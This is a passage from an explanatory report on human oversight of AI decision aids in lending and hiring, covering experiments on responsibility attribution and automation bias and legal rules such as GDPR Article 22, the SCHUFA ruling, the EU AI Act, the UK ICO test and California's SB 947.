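People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the latter three groups did not differ significantly. So participants' sense of responsibility dropped when they no longer had a choice between actions, rather than falling steadily with the number of options. People with one action could still reject it, but that would not have saved the drone. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

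Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, so the participants with six actions were no more responsible for it than those with one, by the philosophers' condition of control. The participants with six actions felt more responsible because they seemed to have had a choice. An employee who can choose between two recommendations based on the same faulty data could be in a similar position.

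Participants with one action also made better decisions than the others, but those with two did not do significantly better than those with six. In this task, restricting the options helped only when it left people with nothing to decide, a position similar to that of the loan consultants who used CleverLoan. This may be because the task was hard for beginners, and an expert might do better with a short list of good options.

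The evidence on how participants judged others is less clear. Faas and colleagues state in their summary that ratings of the AI and its developer did not change with the number of actions, but their detailed results include a significant difference for the AI between the groups with one and six actions. There was no significant difference for the developer. The researchers measured each party's responsibility with a single statement and did not ask about the organisation that had set up the oversight. The crash harmed nobody, and most participants presumably had little experience with drones.

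### When the AI does more of the work

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, studied how observers assign responsibility when a person has a smaller role in a decision. They showed each of 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three versions of a legal case in which a recommendation had given too little weight to mitigating information. In the first, the AI only searched for and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence. In the second, the AI drafted the recommendation with reasons, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and change or reject the draft. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for procedural errors before confirming the recommendation.

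Participants rated the reviewer and the AI separately, from 1 to 7.

| AI's role | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Finds documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Drafts the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

From the first version to the last, observers' rating of the AI's responsibility rose by 2.77, while their rating of the reviewer's responsibility fell by only 1.69. They were therefore not dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the two, as a slider would have forced them to do. In the last version, they rated the AI as more responsible than the human reviewer who had confirmed its recommendation.

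The versions of the story differed in what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily she could intervene. Liu and Li note that they cannot tell which of these differences mattered. They also measured how much control participants thought the reviewer had, and found that it correlated with how responsible participants held her. But the stories had already told participants how much control she had, so part of this correlation may only reflect that they understood what they read.

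The responsibility score combines questions about blame, accountability, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors. Liu and Li stress that it does not measure formal legal liability, and participants did not need legal expertise. Because the records are incomplete, the researchers can no longer establish why they left out 18 of the 318 people, or whether those people had already read a story.

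Unlike the lending studies, earlier experiments included a comparison with a person who decides without help. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes scenarios from courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which the outcome suggested racial bias. Participants held the human decision maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. They held her about as responsible as when a human had advised her.

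The lending experiments found that people blame an employee more when her teammate is an AI than when it is a human. An employer cannot conclude from this that people would blame her more than if she had worked alone. The earlier experiments suggest that people hold her less responsible when she shares the decision with an AI than when she decides alone. They also found that people did not blame her more for using an AI adviser than a human one, perhaps because an adviser has a smaller part in the decision than a teammate.

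### What coworkers think of reliance on AI

Employees who use AI can also lose their colleagues' respect before anything goes wrong. Wu and Jiao (2026), in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour*, surveyed 375 employees of Chinese companies twice, each about one particular coworker. The more the coworker seemed to work with AI, the more respondents suspected that person of being lazy and avoiding responsibility, and the less they helped. The correlation between perceived AI use and help was −0.53.

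The survey cannot show that AI use caused the suspicion. Someone who already dislikes a coworker may watch for signs of AI use and interpret them unkindly. Wu and Jiao took the quality of the relationship into account, but each respondent supplied all the information about the coworker and the help.

In one experiment, 320 full-time employees read about a fictional colleague called Zhang San. In some versions he frequently used AI to write reports and process data, and in others he used it only for minor tasks such as looking things up. The stories also differed in how much his work and the AI's depended on each other. In closely linked tasks, the AI's results affected his later judgements, and the information he added affected its later output.

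When Zhang San used AI often, participants suspected him more of avoiding responsibility, by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if his work was largely separate from the AI's and by 1.28 points if the two were closely linked. Wu and Jiao say the difference arises because it is harder to tell in linked work whether the person or the AI caused a bad result. Frequent use also made participants less willing to help him, by between half a point and one point depending on the statistical model.

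Wu and Jiao conclude that suspected avoidance of responsibility discourages help more than suspected laziness does. Their estimates of the two effects are −0.225 and −0.187, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely, so suspected laziness could have the larger effect. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do for an imaginary colleague.

If the effect carries over to real offices, it could make decision aids harder to supervise. A loan officer who doubts a recommendation may want a colleague's opinion, but the colleague may be less willing to give it if he thinks she uses the aid to protect herself. However, the story did not say whether Zhang San's employer had told him to use AI. Wu and Jiao accept that coworkers may regard AI use as normal when the organisation has approved it and made clear who is responsible for what. A loan officer whose whole department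 has to use the same aid may therefore arouse much less suspicion than Zhang San did.

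## How the law decides whose decision it was

A court has to decide who must explain a refusal, change a procedure or pay, so it cannot leave responsibility spread over several parties as easily as a philosopher can. In Europe, who has these duties depends partly on whether a person or a system made the decision, so organisations have a reason to claim that a person did.

### "Based solely on automated processing"

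Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include the right to ask for a human to intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the result. The person is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

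The nurse's bank could try to avoid these safeguards by pointing to the loan officer's signature. If each signature takes a minute, 240 of them take four hours, whereas 240 real checks of ten minutes each take forty. If a court accepted the officer's signature as human involvement, the nurse would lose her safeguards and gain nothing in return.

Lawyers usually read "solely" less literally. Hirsch (2024), in *Labour law and artificial intelligence*, says the equivalent Swiss rule covers decisions taken "without any real human intervention", and considers the EU's definition the same. On his reading, an algorithm's rejection of a job application remains an automated decision unless a person substantially reviews it.

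### The SCHUFA judgment

A woman identified in court papers as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and requested the deletion of some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

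OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in 2020. She took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, and the court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a credit score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU said yes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

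1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, so the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

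The Court also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank could not give her one either, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The nurse was in a similar position when the officer, the vendor and the managers each referred her to somebody else.

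Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides one. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores and not their production. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender".

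In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over OQ's loan, but the Court looked at who had real authority. This approach is attractive, but it makes the agency's legal position depend on what its clients do. Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score and another reads each applicant's file. By the Court's reasoning, the same calculation would be a decision when SCHUFA sends the score to the first bank, and perhaps only information when it sends it to the second. SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

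Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that whether a score can be a decision was the less clear part of the case, and that the Court settled it by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores is also ambiguous evidence of strong reliance, because it could come from officers who never open a file or from officers who check every file carefully and find that the model is nearly always right. The two groups would differ in what they do when the score is wrong.

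The ruling does not obviously apply to the nurse's vendor. SCHUFA calculated scores itself, from data it held on the people concerned. The CJEU did not have to consider a vendor that sells a bank a program to run on the bank's own data.

### What counts as an explanation

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the CJEU held, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data.

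To satisfy this duty, it may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Advice such as "pay off a little over 4,200 and apply again" is close to what the Court had in mind. A complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because an ordinary customer could not follow either. If the company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court handling the case, so SCHUFA's answer to OQ would no longer end the matter. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and determines how much the customer may see.

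Under the GDPR, the right to information about the model belongs to the customer. A loan consultant who has to defend CleverLoan's refusals cannot use it to find out the criteria, although a bank that must give its customers explanations has a good reason to demand the criteria from its supplier. The GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that fall under Article 22. Oddly, this means that a bank whose officers really do review each file may have to tell its customers less about the model than a bank that automates the decision.

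### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, depends much less on the word "solely". Its rules for high-risk systems also cover aids that only make recommendations, so a bank cannot avoid them by having an employee sign off on the decision. High-risk systems include software for assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding on promotions or dismissals.

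The Act divides the work between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those who do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
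- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

CleverLoan, as the consultants knew it, gave them nothing like the override on this list. The bank would not necessarily be in breach, because the Act requires these abilities for whoever is assigned to oversee the system. The bank could assign someone at head office who never meets a customer, and the consultants would still have no override.

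The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An employer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at work, and inform people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think its use may endanger people's health, safety or rights.

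Neither article sets a minimum time per file, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A bank that trains its officers, gives them an override button and assigns each of them 240 applications a day could claim to have done everything the articles list. A regulator could reply that an officer with so little time lacks "the necessary support". The regulator's reading seems better, but no court has had the chance to confirm it.

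Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this division of duties in *Automation bias in the AI Act*. The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness is hard to enforce, and the bias also arises from a system's design and the context where people use it. That context includes workload and the blame people face for a wrong override, both of which the employer controls.

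These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems in lending and employment from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that gives businesses more time came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the changes by citing the late arrival of technical standards and of national bodies to assess compliance.

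They also weakened a general duty on training. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, and now have to take measures to support that knowledge. The stricter wording for people who oversee high-risk systems remains in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A bank that installs a lending aid in November 2027 and does not change it could remain exempt from Articles 14 and 26 for years. If the model retrains itself on new loans, lawyers will probably argue about whether its design has changed.

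### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a person's nominal involvement is not enough to avoid that classification. The same reform loosened the restrictions on such decisions. The old law prohibited them with three exceptions, as EU law still does. Organisations may now make most of them if they provide safeguards, which resemble the old rights to human intervention and to contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

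The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the test in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*. Somebody must have real influence on the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A person who simply applies the system's output does not count. The people who chose the model's weights may have more real authority over who gets hired than any recruiter, but they do not count either, because they did their work long before any particular applicant appeared and so never considered that applicant.

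The ICO contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use automated recruitment tools, meeting 16 by video and corresponding with the other 21. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates.

These employers generally required hiring managers to review the scores and select candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one of its examples, a tool marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the tool made the decision to reject the reds, even though the manager clicked the button.

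In an invented example, a tool rates 50 of 500 applicants green, 150 amber and 300 red. The manager properly reads all 50 green applications, which are the ones the tool favours, and 50 of the amber ones. The employer can truthfully report that a manager dealt with every application, but 400 of the applicants had no meaningful human involvement in their case. Reading those 400 applications at five minutes each would take her another 33 hours, or about four working days.

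The test therefore applies to each candidate separately, and one round of hiring can include both human and automated decisions. In German traffic-light lending, the bank openly lets the system decide the red cases, so nobody would mistake those decisions for human ones. The employers in the ICO's study seem to have made that mistake sincerely.

The ICO picked organisations that it expected to be using such tools, so 16 out of 37 is not an estimate for British employers in general. Taking part was voluntary and the ICO did not audit the employers, so they may have made their practices look better than they are. All 16 have agreed to act on its recommendations. The details of the test could still change. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reports that the ICO's guidance is in draft, with a final version expected later in 2026 and a statutory code of practice to follow.

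### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that limits automated decisions about employees. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. The law defines such systems to include software that only assists human judgement with a score, classification or recommendation.

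The law also applies when an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output without leaving the decision entirely to it. A human must then corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The dismissed employee must receive written notice that the system was used in this way and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can then ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

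Employers will probably argue about what "primarily" means. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define it. However, once an employee has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This matters because the employee can hardly know how long her manager spent on the file.

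The law is weaker on what counts as corroboration. The reviewer may use personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but she may also rely solely on the data that went into the system. If a faulty clock has recorded a warehouse worker as late on nine mornings, a reviewer who checks the clock's records will find the same nine late mornings, and she will meet the law's requirements when she confirms the dismissal.

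The civil penalty is 500 dollars per violation. A proper review that takes two hours of a manager's time at 60 dollars an hour costs 120 dollars, so the penalty alone justifies it only if the employer's chance of having to pay exceeds 120 / 500 = 24%. In lawsuits, courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which changes the calculation.

This law gives job applicants no protection. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that a broader bill of the same name, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered hiring, promotions and most other employment decisions.

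### Suing the vendor

Applicants who believe that software has rejected them unfairly have instead turned to older laws, and some are suing the companies that make the software. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that use its platform. One rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend and convinced him that no human had read his application, according to the Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*.

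Mobley relies mainly on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. He argues that the rule applies to Workday, a vendor, because it acted as the employers' agent when its tools recommended or rejected candidates for them. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found this argument plausible enough to let the case continue, but dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

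On 22 June 2026 the judge largely rejected another attempt by Workday to end the case. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that claims under California's employment discrimination law and the federal disability law survived, while a claim about Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. Workday had objected that California's law should not apply to applicants and jobs in other states. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that this did not persuade her at this stage because the plaintiffs allege that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California. It also stresses that she has not ruled on the merits, so nobody has yet established that the software discriminates.

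One surviving claim resembles the nurse's complaint. The plaintiffs say that Workday's tools use gaps in employment as a proxy, which can disadvantage people who have been ill or disabled. Workday denies the allegations. In ITPro's article *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that the company's tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

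If that defence succeeds, Mobley would have to pursue the employers one by one. Each may have rejected him only once or twice, and a court can learn as little from one rejection as the loan officer could from three refusals. A pattern across a hundred employers can be seen only by looking at the vendor. This is a practical argument for letting such suits reach vendors, but it does not show that Workday was anyone's agent. That will depend on evidence about how much the employers left to the software, much as the UnitedHealth case depends on what physicians left to nH Predict.

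Job seekers brought a more recent suit, a class action against Eightfold, in California in January 2026. Eightfold's software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they are likely to do in a job. The job seekers argue that these scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, which people have a legal right to see and correct. If a court agrees, Eightfold would have to give applicants information even if its scores neither decide the outcome nor discriminate against anyone. Eightfold calls the claims baseless, and no court had ruled on them by August, according to *When You Can’t Explain a Rejection, You Own the Risk* (Flanagan, 2026), a recruitment company's blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian.

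### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green objects to all of them because research gives little reason to believe people can do what the policies require. People follow wrong advice, override right advice, and do not reliably notice bias.

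If he is right, an oversight rule not only fails but does harm. A government that would have hesitated to buy a dubious system can buy it without misgivings, because the system looks legitimate when an official is supposed to catch its errors. When she misses one, the agency and the vendor can blame her, which makes her the moral crumple zone.

Defenders of oversight rules can accept most of the evidence and still reject the conclusion, because people's ability to oversee a system varies with their working conditions. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who had their own information to compare with the scores, were less likely to follow miscalculated ones. A rule that requires overseers to have authority, competence and support is requiring such conditions. The ICO similarly writes that meaningful human involvement "can work as its own safeguard" if employers apply it to every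 candidate. Its report also illustrates a benefit that Green's argument leaves out. Because the law had a test for human involvement, the regulator could tell 16 employers that theirs did not meet it.

But the ICO tested only whether managers looked at the applications, not whether those who looked made better decisions than the tool. Articles 14 and 26 have the same gap, since an employer can comply without showing that its overseers catch errors. Green's criticism is strongest against rules that any human involvement satisfies, and somewhat weaker where a regulator examines what the human does. It would be much weaker if a law required evidence that the oversight works, but none of the laws described here does.

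### Who pays

| Law | Employee who followed the system | Employer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Normally not | Yes | Yes, if it produces scores on which clients rely heavily |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No | Yes, for poor oversight arrangements | Yes, for a system that people cannot oversee |
| UK data protection law | Normally not | Yes | Not for the employer's decision, though the ICO expects vendors to review their designs and marketing |
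| California's SB 947 | No | Yes | Not as a mere supplier |
| US discrimination law | Rarely | Yes | Undecided until a court rules on Workday |

The employer appears in every row, so a contract under which the vendor's tool "only advises", or a vendor's assurance that the tool is compliant, protects it less than it might hope. The employer may be able to recover some of its losses from the vendor if their contract allows this. A regulator's fine goes to the state, so the nurse would have to claim compensation separately.

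Employees are seldom held personally liable under these laws, but Hirsch notes an exception in Switzerland, where the responsible person in human resources can face a personal penalty for wilfully failing to tell an employee about an automated decision. The penalty is for the concealment, which that person controls, and not for the system's mistakes.

The loan officer could still lose her job. None of these laws prevents a bank that has paid a fine from disciplining the officer who signed the refusal. Article 26 could even make this easier, because it requires the bank to assign oversight to particular people. If the bank assigns her that role without giving her enough time to do it, a regulator should hold the bank responsible, but her manager may still blame her.

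## Ways to bring responsibility and authority back together

An organisation can correct a mismatch between responsibility and authority by giving employees more control over the decisions they answer for, or by moving responsibility to the people who already have that control. Several popular remedies do neither, and instead try to make employees check recommendations more carefully.

### Mapping duties before the system arrives

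Adensamer and colleagues designed VERA, a digital questionnaire, to help organisations find gaps such as the responsibility vacuum before they introduce a decision aid. They developed it with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. It has five blocks of questions, which a bank might answer like this:

1. **Who is involved?** The head of lending, a team leader, the loan officers, the IT department and the vendor. "Nobody" is also a possible answer in the later blocks.
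2. **Who has which task?** The head of lending decided to buy the aid, the vendor develops it, and the officers use it. The IT department installs it, keeps it secure and manages its data. Nobody evaluates it.
3. **Who must solve problems and bear the consequences?** The team leader, if the aid misses its targets or the officers use it incorrectly. The IT department, for faulty installation and security breaches. Nobody, for data protection complaints.
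4. **Who has access and authority?** Only the head of lending can halt the system. The IT department can change how the bank uses it, correct its data and order security measures.
5. **Who can complain to whom?** The officers can complain to the team leader, but she has no set way to reach the head of lending.

The tool compares the answers and produces up to six kinds of warning. This bank should see most of them under the rules Adensamer and colleagues describe.

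| Kind of warning | At this bank |
|---|---|
| A task has nobody assigned to it | Nobody evaluates the aid |
| The evaluator is not independent | None yet, but one would appear if the IT department took on the evaluation |
| Someone is responsible for an area that is not her task | The team leader answers for the officers' use of the aid |
| A responsibility has nobody assigned to it | Data protection complaints |
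| Someone is responsible but lacks the authority to change things | The team leader answers for errors but cannot halt or change the system |
| A necessary channel is missing | The team leader cannot formally reach the head of lending |

Suppose a data error makes the aid refuse everyone who works for a certain hospital. The officers tell the team leader, who must answer for the refusals but can't stop them. The bank could remove the mismatch by letting her halt the aid, or by making the head of lending answer for the aid's errors. VERA does not determine which solution to use, and a bank could also make the warning disappear by typing in a different name.

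The questions on authority cover halting the system, changing its use, correcting data and ordering security measures, but not whether a loan officer may reject a single recommendation or has time to examine it. This omission is important because a bank could get no warnings even if an officer there had 240 applications a day to handle.

Adensamer and colleagues planned to test VERA in case studies but postponed or shelved them because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Instead, they discussed the tool with researchers and with representatives of Austrian employers and employees. These discussions can show whether the questions make sense to people who know the field, but not whether organisations that answer them end up with fewer gaps. Adensamer and colleagues add that the tool may not suit very small organisations or those with hardly any hierarchy.

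### Telling employees that they are responsible

Reminding employees that the decision is theirs takes little effort. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023) tested such a reminder with 93 people, most of them students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the pages behind the overview.

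One group read only how the dashboard worked. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third read that the GDPR required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

| Instruction | Detail pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job |
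|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning made people check more, at least on some measures. The notice made people feel more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the first group. Neither instruction significantly improved people's choices. The warned group still rated its own decisions higher than the first group did (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale), so the warning may have raised confidence more than accuracy.

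The experiment also varied how far the dashboard condensed its ratings. Half of the participants saw one percentage per applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants who saw the single percentage spent less time on the overview but chose about as well as the others.

Instructions may still help, because the task was easy and the groups were small. Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. For the first job, the warned group's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 correct choices below the unwarned group's to 0.7 above it. People who opened more detail pages also tended to choose better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but careful people may simply do both.

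Older research on flight simulations gives more reason for optimism. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the errors that accountability would have to reduce. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map, half of them with an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.7, compared with 83.7 for those without it).

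In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. According to Kupfer and colleagues' summary of the study, it did when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The result therefore doesn't support holding a bank's officers accountable for the number of files they finish.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used a decision aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their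 performance in a flight simulator.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability may help when people answer for how they decide rather than for the result. But expecting to explain their reasoning did not help the participants in their own study, while answering for accuracy did help those in the 2000 study. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that telling participants they are accountable adds little because people in experiments already expect the researchers to judge them.

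A notice also gives an employee no means of checking a recommendation. Drawing on the 2000 study, Adensamer and colleagues propose putting employees in direct contact with the people affected, which might lead employees to examine recommendations more thoroughly. The consultants who used CleverLoan met every customer, but the system gave them no way to act on what they learned.

Training may work better than a reminder. In another flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues cite, people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to check the system did better than those who had not. Two-person crews were as prone to the bias as individuals. Because experiencing a system's failures can influence people more than hearing about them, Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in the system and pointing them out when employees miss them. A bank that did this would need a reliable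 way to catch the planted errors before a customer received the wrong letter.

### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation is supposed to let the employee see when a recommendation is wrong. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) that it can also make her rely on wrong recommendations. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made an initial judgement, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. About half also saw how much each fact about the car had influenced the recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

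On average, each participant gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 0.995 times, and a wrong answer for the AI's right one 0.600 times. Consulting this AI therefore lowered the average participant's score by about 0.4 correct answers out of twelve.

Participants who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then estimated, in standard deviations, how perceived transparency was related to following wrong advice:

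Directly: −0.255

Through more trust in the AI's competence: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211

Through holding the AI more responsible: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217

Total: −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

On this account, understanding the AI helps people resist its errors. But it also makes them trust the AI more and feel that the AI is responsible for the outcome, and these two effects outweigh the benefit.

The evidence that explanations themselves worsen decisions is much weaker. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task, so people who had decided to follow the AI may have rated it as competent to justify their choice. Explanations raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, and multiplying this by 0.173 gives 0.033, a very small effect. The plain correlation between seeing explanations and following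 wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance with 200 people.

People who found the AI more transparent also followed its correct advice more, and the total effect was almost the same size (0.174). They thus tended to follow the AI more in general. Following it more brings no benefit if the AI is right half of the time, but might improve decisions if it is right 90% of the time.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, that help explain why the findings on explanations vary. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. If the screen shows "Reject: the payslip says 1,800, the application says 2,800", a loan officer can compare the two documents in seconds. If it shows "Reject: unstable financial situation", she has to read the whole file to check this, which takes about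 as much effort as assessing the application herself.

This favours short explanations that point to something the officer can look up. It also limits what explanations can do, because some reasons can't be checked against a document. The nurse's officer could have confirmed in seconds that the nurse had been on parental leave, but the refusal would still have been unfair.

### Changing the order and form of the work

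Another approach is to make the employee judge the case before she sees the recommendation. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt automatic acceptance. According to *AI Watchdog*, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But three of them failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among participants who do not much enjoy thinking hard.

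Judging first ensures that an employee has a view of her own, but she may still abandon it. In the car experiment, all the participants judged the price first, yet they gave up about one right answer each.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. But Kupfer and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters who saw an automated ranking after the applications were more satisfied with their decisions than those who saw it before.

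The main drawback for a bank is the extra time this takes the officer, but the bank gets a record of what she thought before the aid could influence her. By comparing these first judgements with her final decisions and later repayments, it can find out how often she corrects the aid's errors and how often she wrongly overrides it.

The software can also show evidence without making a recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with 290 people in Britain, who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with additional information. One group could explore the evidence for and against a theme but received no recommendation.

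This last group took 48.5 seconds per decision, 68% longer than the group that received only a recommendation, which took 28.9 seconds. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

Benk and Miller looked instead at how much evidence people required before they said yes. They used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell yes-cases from no-cases from the willingness to say yes. If H is the share of yes-cases that a person recognises and F the share of no-cases that she wrongly accepts, her threshold is

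c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher c means that she demands more evidence.

For example, two analysts might each check 100 accounts, half of them fraudulent. If one flags 30 of the fraudulent accounts and 5 of the honest ones, c = 0.51. If the other flags 35 and 10, c = 0.16. Both would be right 75 times, but the second would flag twice as many honest accounts.

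In the experiment, a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The threshold was 0.09 lower for people who saw only evidence, but this difference was not significant. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at them, but the recommendations shifted their thresholds too.

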